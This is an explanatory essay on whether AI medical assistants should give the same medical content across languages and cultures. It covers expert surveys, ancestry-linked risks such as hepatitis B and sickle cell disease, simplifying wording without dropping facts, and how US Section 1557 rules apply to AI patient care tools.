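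Some experts don't think medical answers should be the same in every language. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should be consistent across languages or adapt to the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. About four in five anthropologists chose adaptation, while 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language technology researchers chose consistency. The survey didn't separate changing the medical content from changing how it is communicated, so someone who wanted only a more suitable tone might have chosen adaptation.

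The best argument for adaptation is that medical guidelines differ between countries, so giving the same answer everywhere could impose American medicine on everyone. Bui and colleagues point out that American and German-speaking doctors use different tools to estimate the risk of a bone fracture. They also describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks on a standard test because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

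But these differences depend on where people live and what is available there, and an assistant can't reliably infer either from a user's language. A Spanish speaker might live in Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. An assistant can ask which country the user is in and then give everyone there the same medical content in whatever language they choose.

Traditional medicine is a harder case, because some people prefer it for cultural reasons. The assistant can discuss a herbal remedy with anyone who asks, but the evidence for it is the same for every user. Bui and colleagues also found no research on whether users do better with consistent or adapted answers, so the case for either approach still rests mainly on argument.

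### When risk depends on ancestry

Some medical risks differ between groups. Chronic hepatitis B, for example, is far more common among Turkish-born residents of the Netherlands than in the Dutch population as a whole. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is more common in people whose families come from places such as Africa, the Caribbean, the Middle East and India. An assistant that ignored these differences could give bad advice.

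Under the norm, an assistant can use these facts but should get them from the user instead of guessing them from culture. Exposure to the virus raises the risk of hepatitis B, and people who grew up where the virus is common are more likely to have been exposed. A woman with a Turkish name who was born in Rotterdam and vaccinated as a baby may have a lower risk than a man with a Dutch name who grew up in Turkey. The assistant can ask, "Which country were you born in, and have you been vaccinated against hepatitis B?" If it doesn't want to ask, it can tell everyone that people born in countries where the virus is common should get tested.

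An assistant answering a question about pregnancy can mention the blood test for sickle cell disease to every user, because culture and names don't reliably show who carries an affected gene. A child can have the disease only if both parents pass on an affected gene, and many carriers are healthy and don't know they have one. In parts of England where the disease is rare, midwives ask pregnant women about their own family origins and those of the baby's father to decide who needs the test. England also offers the test for every newborn. Asking or testing everyone finds carriers whom a guess based on a name would miss.

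The norm doesn't require giving everyone the same answer regardless of their health, which would be dangerous. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries in the Global South and scored the advice with and without the user's health history. In one case from Pakistan, a user asked how to respond to messages from a former partner. The reply seemed safe on its own, but it received the lowest safety score when the assessment included the user's history of severe suicidal thoughts.

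### When the same facts are not equally clear

Someone who reads little English or isn't used to percentages may learn less than a doctor would from the same answer, so identical wording could favour people who already have the most education.

The content of an answer should stay the same for every user, but the wording can differ. An assistant can translate an answer, use shorter words or add a drawing, as long as it doesn't drop facts to make the answer simpler. For example, "Colonoscopy carries a small risk of perforation" can become "Very rarely, the camera makes a hole in the bowel". Leaving the sentence out would make the answer easier to read but hide the risk.

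The assistant shouldn't guess from a name that someone needs a simpler explanation. It can match the way the user writes and offer to explain anything again. Clinicians sometimes ask patients to describe a plan in their own words, which reveals misunderstandings that asking "Do you understand?" would miss. The assistant could offer a similar check before an important decision.

Developers can also test understanding directly. Suppose they show people the two figures for the invented cancer and ask how many deaths screening prevents per 1,000 people. If 80% of one group answers correctly but only 50% of another does, the explanation is not good enough, even though both groups saw the same figures. The developers should then improve the explanation and test it again, without changing the facts.

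### American rules on patient care tools

US law already bans some unequal treatment of this kind. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 federal rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI. Organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

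These duties have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity, but left the protections for race and national origin in place.

The rule mainly binds health providers and insurers that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals that treat Medicare patients. It generally doesn't apply to a company that offers an assistant directly to consumers, unless the company also receives such funding. A hospital that used the same assistant to decide which patients needed an urgent appointment would have to comply, so unequal advice could break the rule there even if it wouldn't in a general chatbot.

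Even in a hospital, the rule doesn't fully cover inferred culture. The duty to look for risky tools applies to those whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, and an assistant that guesses ethnicity from a name may have no such input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply if the guess led to worse care. Religion isn't on the list, so a hospital whose assistant gave different advice to users it took to be Muslim might break this law only if the difference also amounted to discrimination by race or national origin.
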